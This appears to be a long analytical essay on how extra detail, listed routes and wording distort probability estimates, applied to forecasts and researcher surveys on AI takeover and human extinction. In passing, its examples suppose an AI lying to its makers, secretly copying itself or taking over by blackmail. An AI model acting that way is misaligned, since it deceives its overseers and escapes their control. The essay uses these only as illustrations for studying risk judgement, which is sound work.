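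These results suggest that a respondent who gets one precisely worded question about AI, and thinks in terms of how many cases out of 100, may not be misled at all. But Hertwig left open whether this would also work for probabilities, and it is hard to picture 100 cases of an event that can happen only once. A respondent who gets a takeover story among a dozen other forecasts is also closer to the conditions with filler items, where clear wording didn't help.

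### Which details mislead

Tversky and Kahneman explain the Linda result by representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches their picture of the person or process behind it. A separate group of students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and their average rankings correlated at 0.98 with the rankings by probability. On this account, a detail misleads people when it is in character, even if it is improbable. A story about a power-hungry AI would seem more probable if the AI lied to its makers, and less probable if it apologised to them.

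This can't be the whole explanation. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes experiments in which Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen asked people about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets. The error was as common as in problems like Linda with similar probabilities, even though nobody has a picture of a typical alien from a planet they know nothing about. It was also as common when the two halves of a statement were about different people.

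Tversky and Kahneman asked people which was more probable, that Mr F. had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the second statement. Only 29% did when the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. So people can judge two details together more probable than one of them alone even when the details are unconnected, but a connection can make this error more common.

Tentori offers a more exact version of representativeness. She argues that people respond to how much the evidence *raises* the probability of a detail, and not to how probable the detail is. In one of her experiments, O. has a degree in violin performance, and people chose the most probable of three statements:

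- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most people thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, but of those who chose a longer statement, 83% chose the one that mentioned music lessons. If the same holds for takeover stories, saying that an AI secretly copies itself is more misleading than saying that a company has a website, which would be almost certain in any story.

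#### Averaging

Another theory is that people average the probabilities of the parts, giving more weight to the less likely one. Someone who gives takeover a 12% chance and an added detail an 80% chance, and puts 70% of the weight on takeover, would give the combination 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 80%, or 32.4%. If so, likely details should mislead people most, and a story should seem more probable with each one added.

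An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, so averaging can't explain the answers that fall outside that range. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a runner who might run a fast second half-mile and might finish the mile in under four minutes, and 48% ranked the two together above each of them separately. Averaging also predicts that the error should be very common for every pair of events, with a rate of at least 50% even when random noise is added to the theory. Costello and Watts cite an experiment by John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon in which the rate was between 48% and 84% when one event was likely and the other unlikely, but between 7% and 54% when both were unlikely. Tentori's umbrella example is also a problem for averaging, which predicts more wrong answers for the more likely detail.

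#### Random error

Costello and Watts think that people do follow probability theory, but with random errors. In their model, someone estimates a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those that contain the event, and has a chance *d* of misreading each one. The average estimate is then

(1 − 2d) × P(A) + d

This pulls all estimates towards 50%. Each estimate also varies by chance, so if "A" and "A and B" have similar probabilities, the estimate for "A and B" will sometimes be higher. But this can happen at most half the time, which doesn't fit the 85% for Linda. In their later paper, they therefore add that people make slightly more errors with combinations, because there are two things to check. They fitted the theory to estimates that people gave after looking at sets of coloured shapes, and found error rates of 5% for single properties and 9% for combinations.

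With these rates, the average estimates put rare events in the wrong order. Suppose the probability of takeover is 2% and that of takeover by blackmail is 1%. The average estimate would be 0.90 × 2% + 5%, or 6.8%, for takeover and 0.82 × 1% + 9%, or 9.8%, for takeover by blackmail. If the probabilities were 12% and 4.8% instead, the average estimates would be 15.8% and 12.9%, which are in the right order. So the theory predicts that detail misleads most when it lowers the probability only slightly in absolute terms, as it must when the outcome is already very unlikely.

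The theory can reproduce most of Fisk and Pidgeon's results to within a few percentage points, but the fit is less impressive because Costello and Watts used the observed error rates as an input to their simulation. It is also unclear how the theory applies to AI takeover, since nobody has past takeovers to recall. Costello and Watts say memory is only one possible source of random error. But an error rate of 5% would make the average estimate 5% even for an impossible event, and the forecasters in Istanbul gave far lower estimates.

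#### Surprise

Maguire and colleagues argue that people judge likelihood by surprise. If so, the effect should shrink when there is nothing to learn. They gave 85 computer science students a short description of Linda, and 64% chose "feminist bank teller" over "bank teller" as more likely. Another 106 students read that programmers had searched a social media database using randomly selected criteria and found one record. The criteria matched Linda's description. In this group, 39% chose "feminist bank teller".

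The result fits their theory, but other theories can explain it too. A database search makes it easier to see that the feminist bank tellers are a subset of the bank tellers, especially for people who study computer science. Maguire and colleagues explain the remaining 39% by saying that those students still imagined a real person they could learn more about. They explain bets by saying that people don't bet against someone who may know more. Neither explanation works for the dice, because a fair die is their own example of something nobody can learn from. Most students with real money at stake still chose the longer sequence.

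None of these theories fits all the evidence, but most of them predict a similar effect in takeover stories. An unlikely ending becomes more convincing when the writer adds details that seem likely in themselves and closely connected to it, and a writer who wants a plausible story will choose such details. We can't use the experiments to estimate how large the effect would be, because Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common the errors are elsewhere.

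### AI models as respondents

People now also ask AI models for probabilities, and the models can make the same error. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev 1.13.0, a TypeSafe AI model that makes fast decisions for other software. It returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text.

The researchers gave Jev a well-known conjunction problem 500 times and an edited version 500 times. Both versions asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose the right answer every time on the original and the wrong answer every time on the edited version. On the edited version, it gave the right answer an average probability of less than 3%, and its average confidence in its choices was about 95%.

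Five hundred answers to one question are weak evidence about other questions, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios and collected 500 answers to each. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 answers. It was always right on 11 scenarios and always wrong on 9. In two others, it went from always wrong to always right when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

Jev may have seen the original problem in its training data, which would explain the perfect score, but Imperatrice and colleagues say their results don't establish this. The results also don't show how often models that reason at length before answering make the error. They show that a model's success on a famous problem is poor evidence that it will follow the conjunction rule elsewhere.

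## Experiments on listing the ways an event could happen

The experiments with Linda and with the Istanbul forecasters added conditions with "and", which can never raise a probability. A list of routes to an event uses "or", which can never lower one:

P(A or B) ≥ P(A)

An AI takeover by blackmail or hacking is at least as likely as a takeover by blackmail, because the first category includes every case in the second. If a list of methods ends with "or any other means", it covers every possible takeover, so the examples in it shouldn't change the estimate.

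Psychologists use the word "unpacking" for replacing a general event with a list of the specific ways it could happen. They have studied how it affects judgements about illnesses, car trouble, murder trials and travel plans, but these experiments did not cover AI takeover. Using their results to predict the effect of takeover stories assumes that people judge an event with no precedent in much the same way.

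### Support theory

The best-known explanation is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed in *Support Theory*. They argue that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. A person compares how much evidence she can find for one description, called its support, with how much she can find for the alternative. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis H and s(A) is the support for the alternative A, then

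judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Listing the ways an event could happen can make the event seem more likely. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, or make the ones they had already thought of more prominent.

Suppose a respondent finds nine times as much support for "no AI takeover" as for "AI takeover". She will give takeover a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a list of three routes to takeover doubles its support, her estimate rises to 2/(2 + 9), or about 18%, although she is still judging the same event. A list of ways for people to keep control of AI might then double the support for "no takeover", which would return her estimate to 10%.

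Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They described a 67-year-old farmer with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, and asked each physician for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this admission | 14% |
| Survives admission but dies within a year | 26% |
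| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these has to happen, so the estimates should add up to 100%. They add up to 164%.

Support theory can account for a total like this. For example, four outcomes might each have a support of 1 when named. A physician who is asked about one of them should give the other three a combined support of 3, but if he thinks of them only as "anything else", he may give them 1.5. He will then give the outcome he is asked about a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. If physicians do this for each of the four outcomes, the probabilities add up to 160%.

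A simpler explanation would be that people overestimate the chance of whatever a researcher asks them about. To check this, Redelmeier and colleagues showed the same case to 149 medical students. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. When there are only two possibilities, naming one brings the other to mind, and the excess disappears. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were given was likely.

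A respondent given one takeover story is much like a physician given one prognosis. The story describes one future in detail and groups all the others as "anything else", so support theory predicts that the respondent will overestimate its probability. If researchers gave each of ten groups a different story, the groups' average estimates could easily add up to more than the same people's estimate for takeover in general. Asking only whether AI will take over should reduce this problem, because there are just two possible answers.

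Naming more of the alternatives to a possibility can lower the probability people give it. Redelmeier and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior doctors at Stanford. Half divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave gastroenteritis 31% on average. The other half had a longer list, which also included appendicitis and two other conditions, and gave gastroenteritis 16%.

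In a master's thesis on medical diagnosis, Leblanc (1996) found that suggesting alternatives lowered people's belief in a diagnosis only if the alternatives were plausible. When the original diagnosis was much more plausible than the alternatives, suggesting them raised people's belief in it. By analogy, a takeover story might seem less likely beside a plausible account of how people keep control of AI, and more likely beside an implausible one.

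### Missing branches

The junior doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The long list named some of those other diagnoses, and the doctors who saw it gave the named and unnamed ones a combined 69%. So the doctors with the short list gave too little probability to the diagnoses missing from it.

Engineers have the same problem with fault trees, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied what happens when some branches are missing. They gave college students a full tree of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as battery and fuel problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other students got a tree with three of the named branches removed and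 a warning that the categories shown probably didn't cover everything.

The researchers describe the results in a later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems", and another 39% under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put only about twice 7.8% there, and spread the rest over the branches they could see. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

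In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought cars were less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list can therefore distort both the share people assign to each cause and their estimate for the whole event.

People might neglect the missing branches because they don't think of the missing causes, because they count them under one of the branches shown, or because they trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) compared explanations of this kind in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* and concluded that the main danger is that the tree affects which causes come to mind.

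Researchers sometimes give people a list of AI scenarios, as a 2021 survey did with five. Based on the fault-tree results, we should expect respondents to put too much probability on the listed scenarios and too little on "other". This would be worse for AI takeover than for cars, because mechanics have seen most of the things that go wrong with a car, but neither AI experts nor the researchers who write the list can check it against past takeovers.

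It is less clear that the longer list gives the right answer. The two groups of students gave inconsistent estimates of how often ignitions fail, and either group could have been wrong. A respondent who raises her estimate for takeover from 5% to 12% after seeing a list of routes may have corrected an oversight, or may just be impressed by the list's length.

### One estimate for a whole list

In the experiments with junior doctors and fault trees, people gave a separate estimate for each item. The effect is less reliable when people see a list and give one estimate for the whole list.

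Listing the ways an event could happen sometimes raises people's estimates of its probability. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, describes a 1997 experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky had people read about a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The other judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury", which is the same outcome, and gave a higher median estimate. Presumably some people in the first group had forgotten about hung juries.

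But a list can also lower the estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, told students about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions are about the same event, but tarantulas are a typical thing for a child to hate and horses are not. Across several problems like this one, with 162 students in all, the average estimates were:

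- No example: 56.2
- Typical example: 57.3
- Untypical example: 44.6

Some students had instead memorised a list of words that included the example, and then answered a version of the question that left it out. Their average was about 55 whether the example was typical or not. So having horses in mind didn't lower the estimate unless the question mentioned them.

Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples had no effect and untypical ones lowered the estimate. In one case, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". They explain this by proposing that people judge a general category by its typical members, and that examples in the question replace those members instead of adding to them. People asked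 about death from disease will think of cancer or heart disease without help, but after reading "cirrhosis" they may think mostly about cirrhosis.

This is a serious problem for support theory as Tversky and Koehler first stated it, because in that version, a list can't reduce support. According to Sloman and colleagues, an untypical example should still raise estimates if it has strong evidence behind it, since it replaces weaker examples.

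The variety of the examples matters too. *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* reports four experiments with 1,115 people in total. One question was how likely an Italian businessman was to travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Another version replaced Budapest and Prague with Marseilles and Helsinki. Overall, people gave higher probabilities when the examples were diverse, perhaps because three cities in eastern Europe made them forget about the rest of the continent.

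These results make it hard to predict how a list of examples will affect an estimate for AI takeover. If someone already pictures takeover as a rogue AI hacking into military computers, adding "for example, by hacking into military computers" should change their estimate very little. Adding "for example, by cornering the world market in fertiliser" might lower it, even though the example rules nothing out. Listing three different kinds of takeover should produce a higher estimate than listing three versions of the hacking story. A researcher who adds examples only to clarify the question could raise or lower the estimates without noticing.

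### Routes with probabilities attached

A list can also lower the estimate if it includes a probability for each route. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor call this the unlikelihood effect. In the first experiment in their paper *The Unlikelihood Effect*, everyone read that each person had a 58% chance of getting a new infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single type of flea caused it. A second read the names of seven types of flea that could cause it. A third read the same seven names with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%.

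The 376 participants then used an unnumbered slider, scored from 0 to 100, to mark how likely people were to get the infection. The average was 56.2 with one flea, 61.1 with seven fleas and 47.9 with seven fleas and their probabilities. The names alone raised the estimate, as support theory predicts, but adding the probabilities lowered it by a larger amount.

Mentioning one small additional probability can make an event seem less likely. In another experiment, some people read that a medicine caused headaches in 70% of patients by interacting with one protein. Others read that it caused headaches in 70.001% of patients, 70% through one protein and 0.001% through another. The second group rated a headache as less likely, at 6.9 on a ten-point scale compared with 7.5 for the first group.

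Karmarkar and Kupor think that low probabilities prompt people to consider reasons why the outcome might not happen. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, propose instead that some people get the arithmetic wrong. They reanalysed the original data and found that in most of the experiments, most people who saw several probabilities gave answers close to the correct total. A small group gave very low answers, which pulled the average down.

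Ingendahl and colleagues then repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them. The effect was strong among people who didn't mention the 58% in their explanations, and absent among those who did. People may have made up these explanations afterwards, but the results of further experiments were consistent with them. Showing people a pie chart of the probabilities made the effect much smaller. The effect disappeared when people first solved a similar problem about car ownership that required them to add percentages.

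The same aids only weakened the effect in other scenarios, so that isn't the whole explanation. One scenario listed 21 ways in which a lack of vitamin B12 could harm the immune system, with a probability for each and no total. The effect there was very strong, and it remained large even after a pie chart reduced it. Only eight of the people who saw the list correctly reported that the probabilities added up to 96%. In the pollen scenario, people read that they had an 86% chance of an allergic reaction, 46% from one pollen and 40% from another. Practising the addition beforehand roughly halved the effect, and some of it remained after excluding people who failed the practice problem or forgot the 86%.

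The vitamin experiment is the closest to a discussion of AI takeover, since nobody can tell readers the true total. In the earlier example, forty separate routes to takeover at 0.5% each add up to 20%. Some readers of such a list will probably give an estimate closer to 0.5%, and the average estimate may be well below 20%. If the list left out the numbers, readers might well give takeover a higher probability than its writer did. These effects apply only to alternative routes, not to successive conditions in one story.

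### Political experts and imagined alternatives

People in these experiments read short lists written by someone else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts who imagined detailed scenarios about their own subject, which is closer to what AI researchers do when they think about takeover.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts on world politics how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at different points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some experts first broke the violent endings down into more specific ones and considered how each could have come about. They gave violence a higher probability than the others did, and their probabilities for peace and violence added up to more than 100%.

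Peace and violence were the only two possibilities, yet the experts' estimates for them added up to more than 100%, whereas the medical students' total had stayed near 100%. The experts had thought through only the ways a war could have started. This made war seem likelier to them, but they didn't lower their estimates for peace by the same amount.

Tetlock describes similar exercises about the future in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts considered possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan. Working through detailed scenarios again pushed the total of their probabilities above 100%, and it didn't make their forecasts more accurate overall.

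The experts most affected were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many different ideas and are comfortable with exceptions. Hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, more easily dismissed scenarios that didn't fit it. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they could see how almost any scenario might happen, so they gave too much probability to too many of them.

If the same is true of AI, choosing open-minded experts with a good forecasting record won't prevent the problem, and might make it worse. Given a list of detailed takeover stories, such an expert may commit the conjunction fallacy within each one, and may then give the stories together more probability than she would give to takeover as a whole. If the stories can't overlap, she can at least add up her answers and check whether the total exceeds her estimate for takeover.

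## Surveys of AI researchers and the conditions they leave unstated

The experiments described so far were about bank tellers, heart attacks and fleas. The nearest equivalent for AI takeover is a survey that gave different AI researchers broader and narrower versions of the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and published in a journal two years later. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 people replied.

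### Three versions of one question

Each respondent got one of three versions of the question at random. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the first, the cause was future AI advances. In the second, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the end of the first.

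| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second version is narrower than the first because AI could also destroy humanity while following someone's instructions, such as to design a virus. The third is narrower because it adds a deadline. Under the conjunction rule, neither should have received higher answers than the first. The deadline lowered the answers, but the added cause raised them.

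(In their text, Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave *more* than 10%, while their chart has "10% or higher". The chart must be right. If 51% of people had given more than 10% on the second version, its median would be above 10%.)

The means were higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the first version. The mean for the third was 14.4%, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", although the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive.

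### Why did the added cause raise the answers?

The median doubled because of a small difference in answers. Most people answer questions like this with round numbers. Suppose 47 out of 100 respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, so the median is 5%. If four people change their answers from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

A gap of four percentage points could easily be chance. On a standard statistical test, groups of this size would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven even if the wording made no difference. The six-point drop from adding the deadline is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap at least that large only about one time in ninety.

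However, the same thing had happened in a 2022 survey with much smaller groups, where the median was also 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for human inability to control AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, suggested at the time that this might be because different people had answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. If half of all researchers would answer 10% or more to either question, the medians would differ in this direction by chance in about a quarter of surveys, and in two consecutive surveys about one time in sixteen. Chance is therefore still a possible explanation, but a less likely one than it was in 2022.

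The conjunction fallacy is the obvious alternative explanation. Loss of control gives the catastrophe a cause, much as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Istanbul, and nobody saw both versions. But adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' average estimate, while adding loss of control had no effect of that size. AI researchers may already think of loss of control when they read the version that doesn't mention it, just as the forecasters who read only about a fall in oil consumption probably thought of a rise in prices.

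Some respondents may also have read the second version as a conditional question. It mentions "human inability to control" AI as though this were a fact, so a hurried reader could give the probability of catastrophe assuming that it is. This misreading would explain the whole gap if it moved just one respondent in 25 from below 10% to above it.

Others may not have thought of the second version as part of the first. Someone who blames technological disasters on bad governance rather than technology might give a low probability to "AI advances" causing extinction and a higher one to human failure causing it. Grace and her colleagues had test respondents say aloud what they thought the questions meant, which should catch common misunderstandings but probably not one that affects 4% of people.

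The last possibility is that the second version reminded people of a route they had overlooked. About half the respondents had earlier rated their concern about eleven scenarios, including one in which a powerful AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe. If a reminder explains the gap, the gap should be smaller among these respondents, because they had just been reminded. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised data online, so someone could check this.

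In the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, Grace argues that the narrower versions set a minimum for the broader one. If people give at least 5% to a catastrophe within 100 years, they presumably give at least 5% to a catastrophe at any time. She concludes that the typical researcher sees a risk of at least 5%. By the same reasoning, the second version should set a minimum of 10% for AI catastrophes of all kinds, but the people who got the first version gave a median of 5%. The argument works only if people at least roughly follow the conjunction rule, and the answers to the second version are a reason to doubt that they do. It is safer to apply the argument to the version with the deadline, which lowered the answers, than to the one with the added cause.

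All these answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and the *FAQ* says the results will be out soon. They had still not appeared in March 2026, when the person who set up Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a betting market on one of the medians, extended its deadline to wait for them.

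### How people with the same beliefs can give different answers

Even a carefully worded survey question leaves some conditions unstated. "How likely is AI takeover by 2100?" doesn't specify whether to assume that AI keeps improving, whether a takeover that people later reverse would count, or whether anyone has to die. Respondents have to settle these conditions themselves, and they usually do so without noticing.

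Suppose everyone who takes a survey has the same beliefs. They think there is an 80% chance that by 2100 someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. If AGI arrives, they think there is a 15% chance that it takes over by 2100, and they think takeover is impossible without it. If there is a takeover, they think there is a 70% chance that it is permanent and a 30% chance that it leads to human extinction.

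| What the respondent takes the question to mean | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI and AI takes over | 0.8 × 0.15 | 12% |
| AI takes over, assuming that someone builds AGI | 0.15 | 15% |
| Someone builds AGI and AI takes over permanently | 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.7 | 8.4% |
| Someone builds AGI, AI takes over and humans die out | 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.3 | 3.6% |

The highest answer is more than four times the lowest, even though these people agree about everything. If equal numbers of them read the question in each of the four ways, the average would be 9.75%, which is not the right answer under any of the four readings.

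A survey can also record two people as agreeing when they disagree. Suppose one respondent gives a 12% probability of AI takeover without assuming that AGI arrives. Another thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2100 and a 12% chance of takeover if it arrives. If he assumes AGI when he answers, he will also say 12%, but without that assumption his answer would be 3.6%.

Respondents can read the same survey question very differently. One might assume that governments will regulate AI strictly, and another that they will do nothing. If the first answers 2% and the second 20%, they may still agree entirely about the risk at any given level of regulation.

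*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* did put a condition of this kind into its question. It reused the first version from the 2023 survey but added a parenthetical with the word "unimpeded", which seems to make the question conditional on nobody holding AI back. Before the event, the audience at Harvard gave a mean probability of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The whole difference can't be attributed to the extra word, because the audience had also chosen to come to an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later. The study lists all of these as likely reasons but can't separate their effects.

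### When the survey states the assumption

Grace and colleagues also asked nearly all their respondents a question that explicitly assumes something like AGI. Respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then had to divide 100% between five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

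In the invented example, assuming AGI raised the answer from 12% to 15%, but in the survey, the answers that assumed HLMI were lower on average than those that didn't. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first extinction question, and 38% of people gave at least 10%, compared with 47%. The median was 5% for both questions.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is a weighted average of the chance if HLMI arrives and the chance if it never does. If it is 9% with HLMI and 16.2% overall, it must be higher than 16.2% without HLMI. Someone who thought HLMI 90% likely would need to put the chance of catastrophe without it at 81%. Weaker AI could do terrible harm, and might do so before HLMI arrives, but few people can have had that in mind. "Extremely bad" is also a looser description than "extinction or similarly permanent and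 severe disempowerment", so it should have received the higher probability.

The question format is a more likely explanation. People who divide 100% between five outcomes have to think about the four that aren't catastrophes, and support theory predicts that this will lower their estimate for the fifth. The extinction questions named only the catastrophe. If this explanation is right, the effect of the format was large enough to hide the effect of the assumption completely.

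Another pair of questions in the survey produced a much larger gap. One asked when HLMI would be feasible, and the other asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which the survey calls full automation of labour. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116, even though the two questions sound nearly the same, since a job consists of tasks.

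Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". People answering the full-automation question could allow for wars, economic collapse or anything else that might stop progress. Grace and colleagues mention this difference as a possible reason for the gap between the forecasts, and it may explain part of it. The forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, only four years away, and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The assumption can't be the main reason for the gap in these early years, because very few people can have expected science to collapse within four years.

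The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, shop workers, surgeons and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

This gap matters for questions about takeover. Many people think AI could take over only once it can outperform humans at nearly everything, so their estimate of takeover by some date depends on an unstated estimate of when AI will reach that level. The same researcher might put that date in the 2040s or in the next century, depending on which description of advanced AI came to mind.

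The survey also shows that answers can change a lot when the same question is asked in a different form. Half the respondents gave the probability of HLMI by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which its probability would reach certain levels. The first group's combined forecast put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The effect of adding a cause to the extinction question looks small by comparison.

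### Which catastrophe?

According to AI Impacts, one of the survey's main limitations is that it isn't clear what respondents imagined when they gave a probability for extinction or something similar. The group chose the broad wording because it cares about anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. But some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction, and Grace reports that AI researchers often seem more worried about other things. She adds that the word "extinction" might bring different causes to mind from "disempowerment". One respondent might picture an engineered plague and another might picture machines quietly running the economy, in which case they would be judging very different stories.

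A question about worries in general doesn't specify even an outcome. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The team found "a very different story" from the familiar one about existential threats. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, the spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. They point out that a scenario might seem concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results can't separate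 these reasons.

People who work on AI risk don't seem to read questions more uniformly than most AI researchers do, even though they have thought about such distinctions much more. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. One wouldn't count it as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no humans like us around. Another put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. A third wondered how much control most of us have over our time today.

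The question didn't mention AI either. One attendee said most of the probability came from the knock-on effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Quoting the 25% as an estimate for AI takeover adds a cause that some respondents had not assumed.

The same person can assign very different probabilities to AI takeover and human extinction. In a discussion of these results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction within three centuries. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next ten years that leads to extinction. His answer to a survey would therefore depend on whether it asked about takeover or about extinction resulting from it.

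#### Bensinger's survey

The best evidence of how the reading of a question alone changes the answer is a small 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical research on AI safety. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems hadn't done what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%.

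Bensinger left space for comments, and several people used it to say what they would have answered if they had understood the second question differently:

| Answer given | Answer on another reading | What the other reading changes |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 38% | Takes "what the deployers intended" literally, even when they intend harm |
| 50% | 15% | Takes the question narrowly, leaving out cases such as never building advanced AI |
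| 96% | 85% | Leaves out deployers who didn't care what the AI would do |

These are the same people with the same beliefs, yet one person's estimate could change by a factor of more than three. Another respondent couldn't tell whether "drastically less" meant that we destroy the world or that we build a wonderful future that could have been even better. This respondent gave 20% as a compromise, so the answer doesn't match either reading.

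Readers of the results then argued about how much of the future's value would have to be lost to count as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger thought 10% was enough, since 10% of everything humanity might ever achieve is an enormous amount. Others pointed to the philosopher Toby Ord, who reserves the term for cases in which most of humanity's potential is gone. Bensinger had left the threshold vague because he expected most AI catastrophes to destroy nearly all the value. That is reasonable given his views, but a person who expects milder failures would have to guess the threshold.

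#### Five scenarios and a definition

At about the same time, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed a similar group of 135 researchers and got 75 replies. The respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%.

That is much lower than the 30% in Bensinger's survey, even though Clarke's question included people misusing AI and Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended. So the narrower question again got the higher answer. But this comparison is far weaker than the one in the 2023 survey, because respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two questions. Bensinger's colleagues, who are unusually pessimistic, made up 19% of the respondents who named an employer in his survey and 2% in Clarke's. Clarke's respondents also chose from a list of probabilities with fourteen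 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

The main part of their survey asked people to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide 100% between five scenarios and "other". The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other". Multiplying a typical scenario's median by the 10% for any catastrophe gives roughly 1%, although multiplying medians doesn't generally give a median. Each of the five was a broad type of catastrophe, without the names and dates of a takeover story, and it still had only about a tenth of the probability of the outcome.

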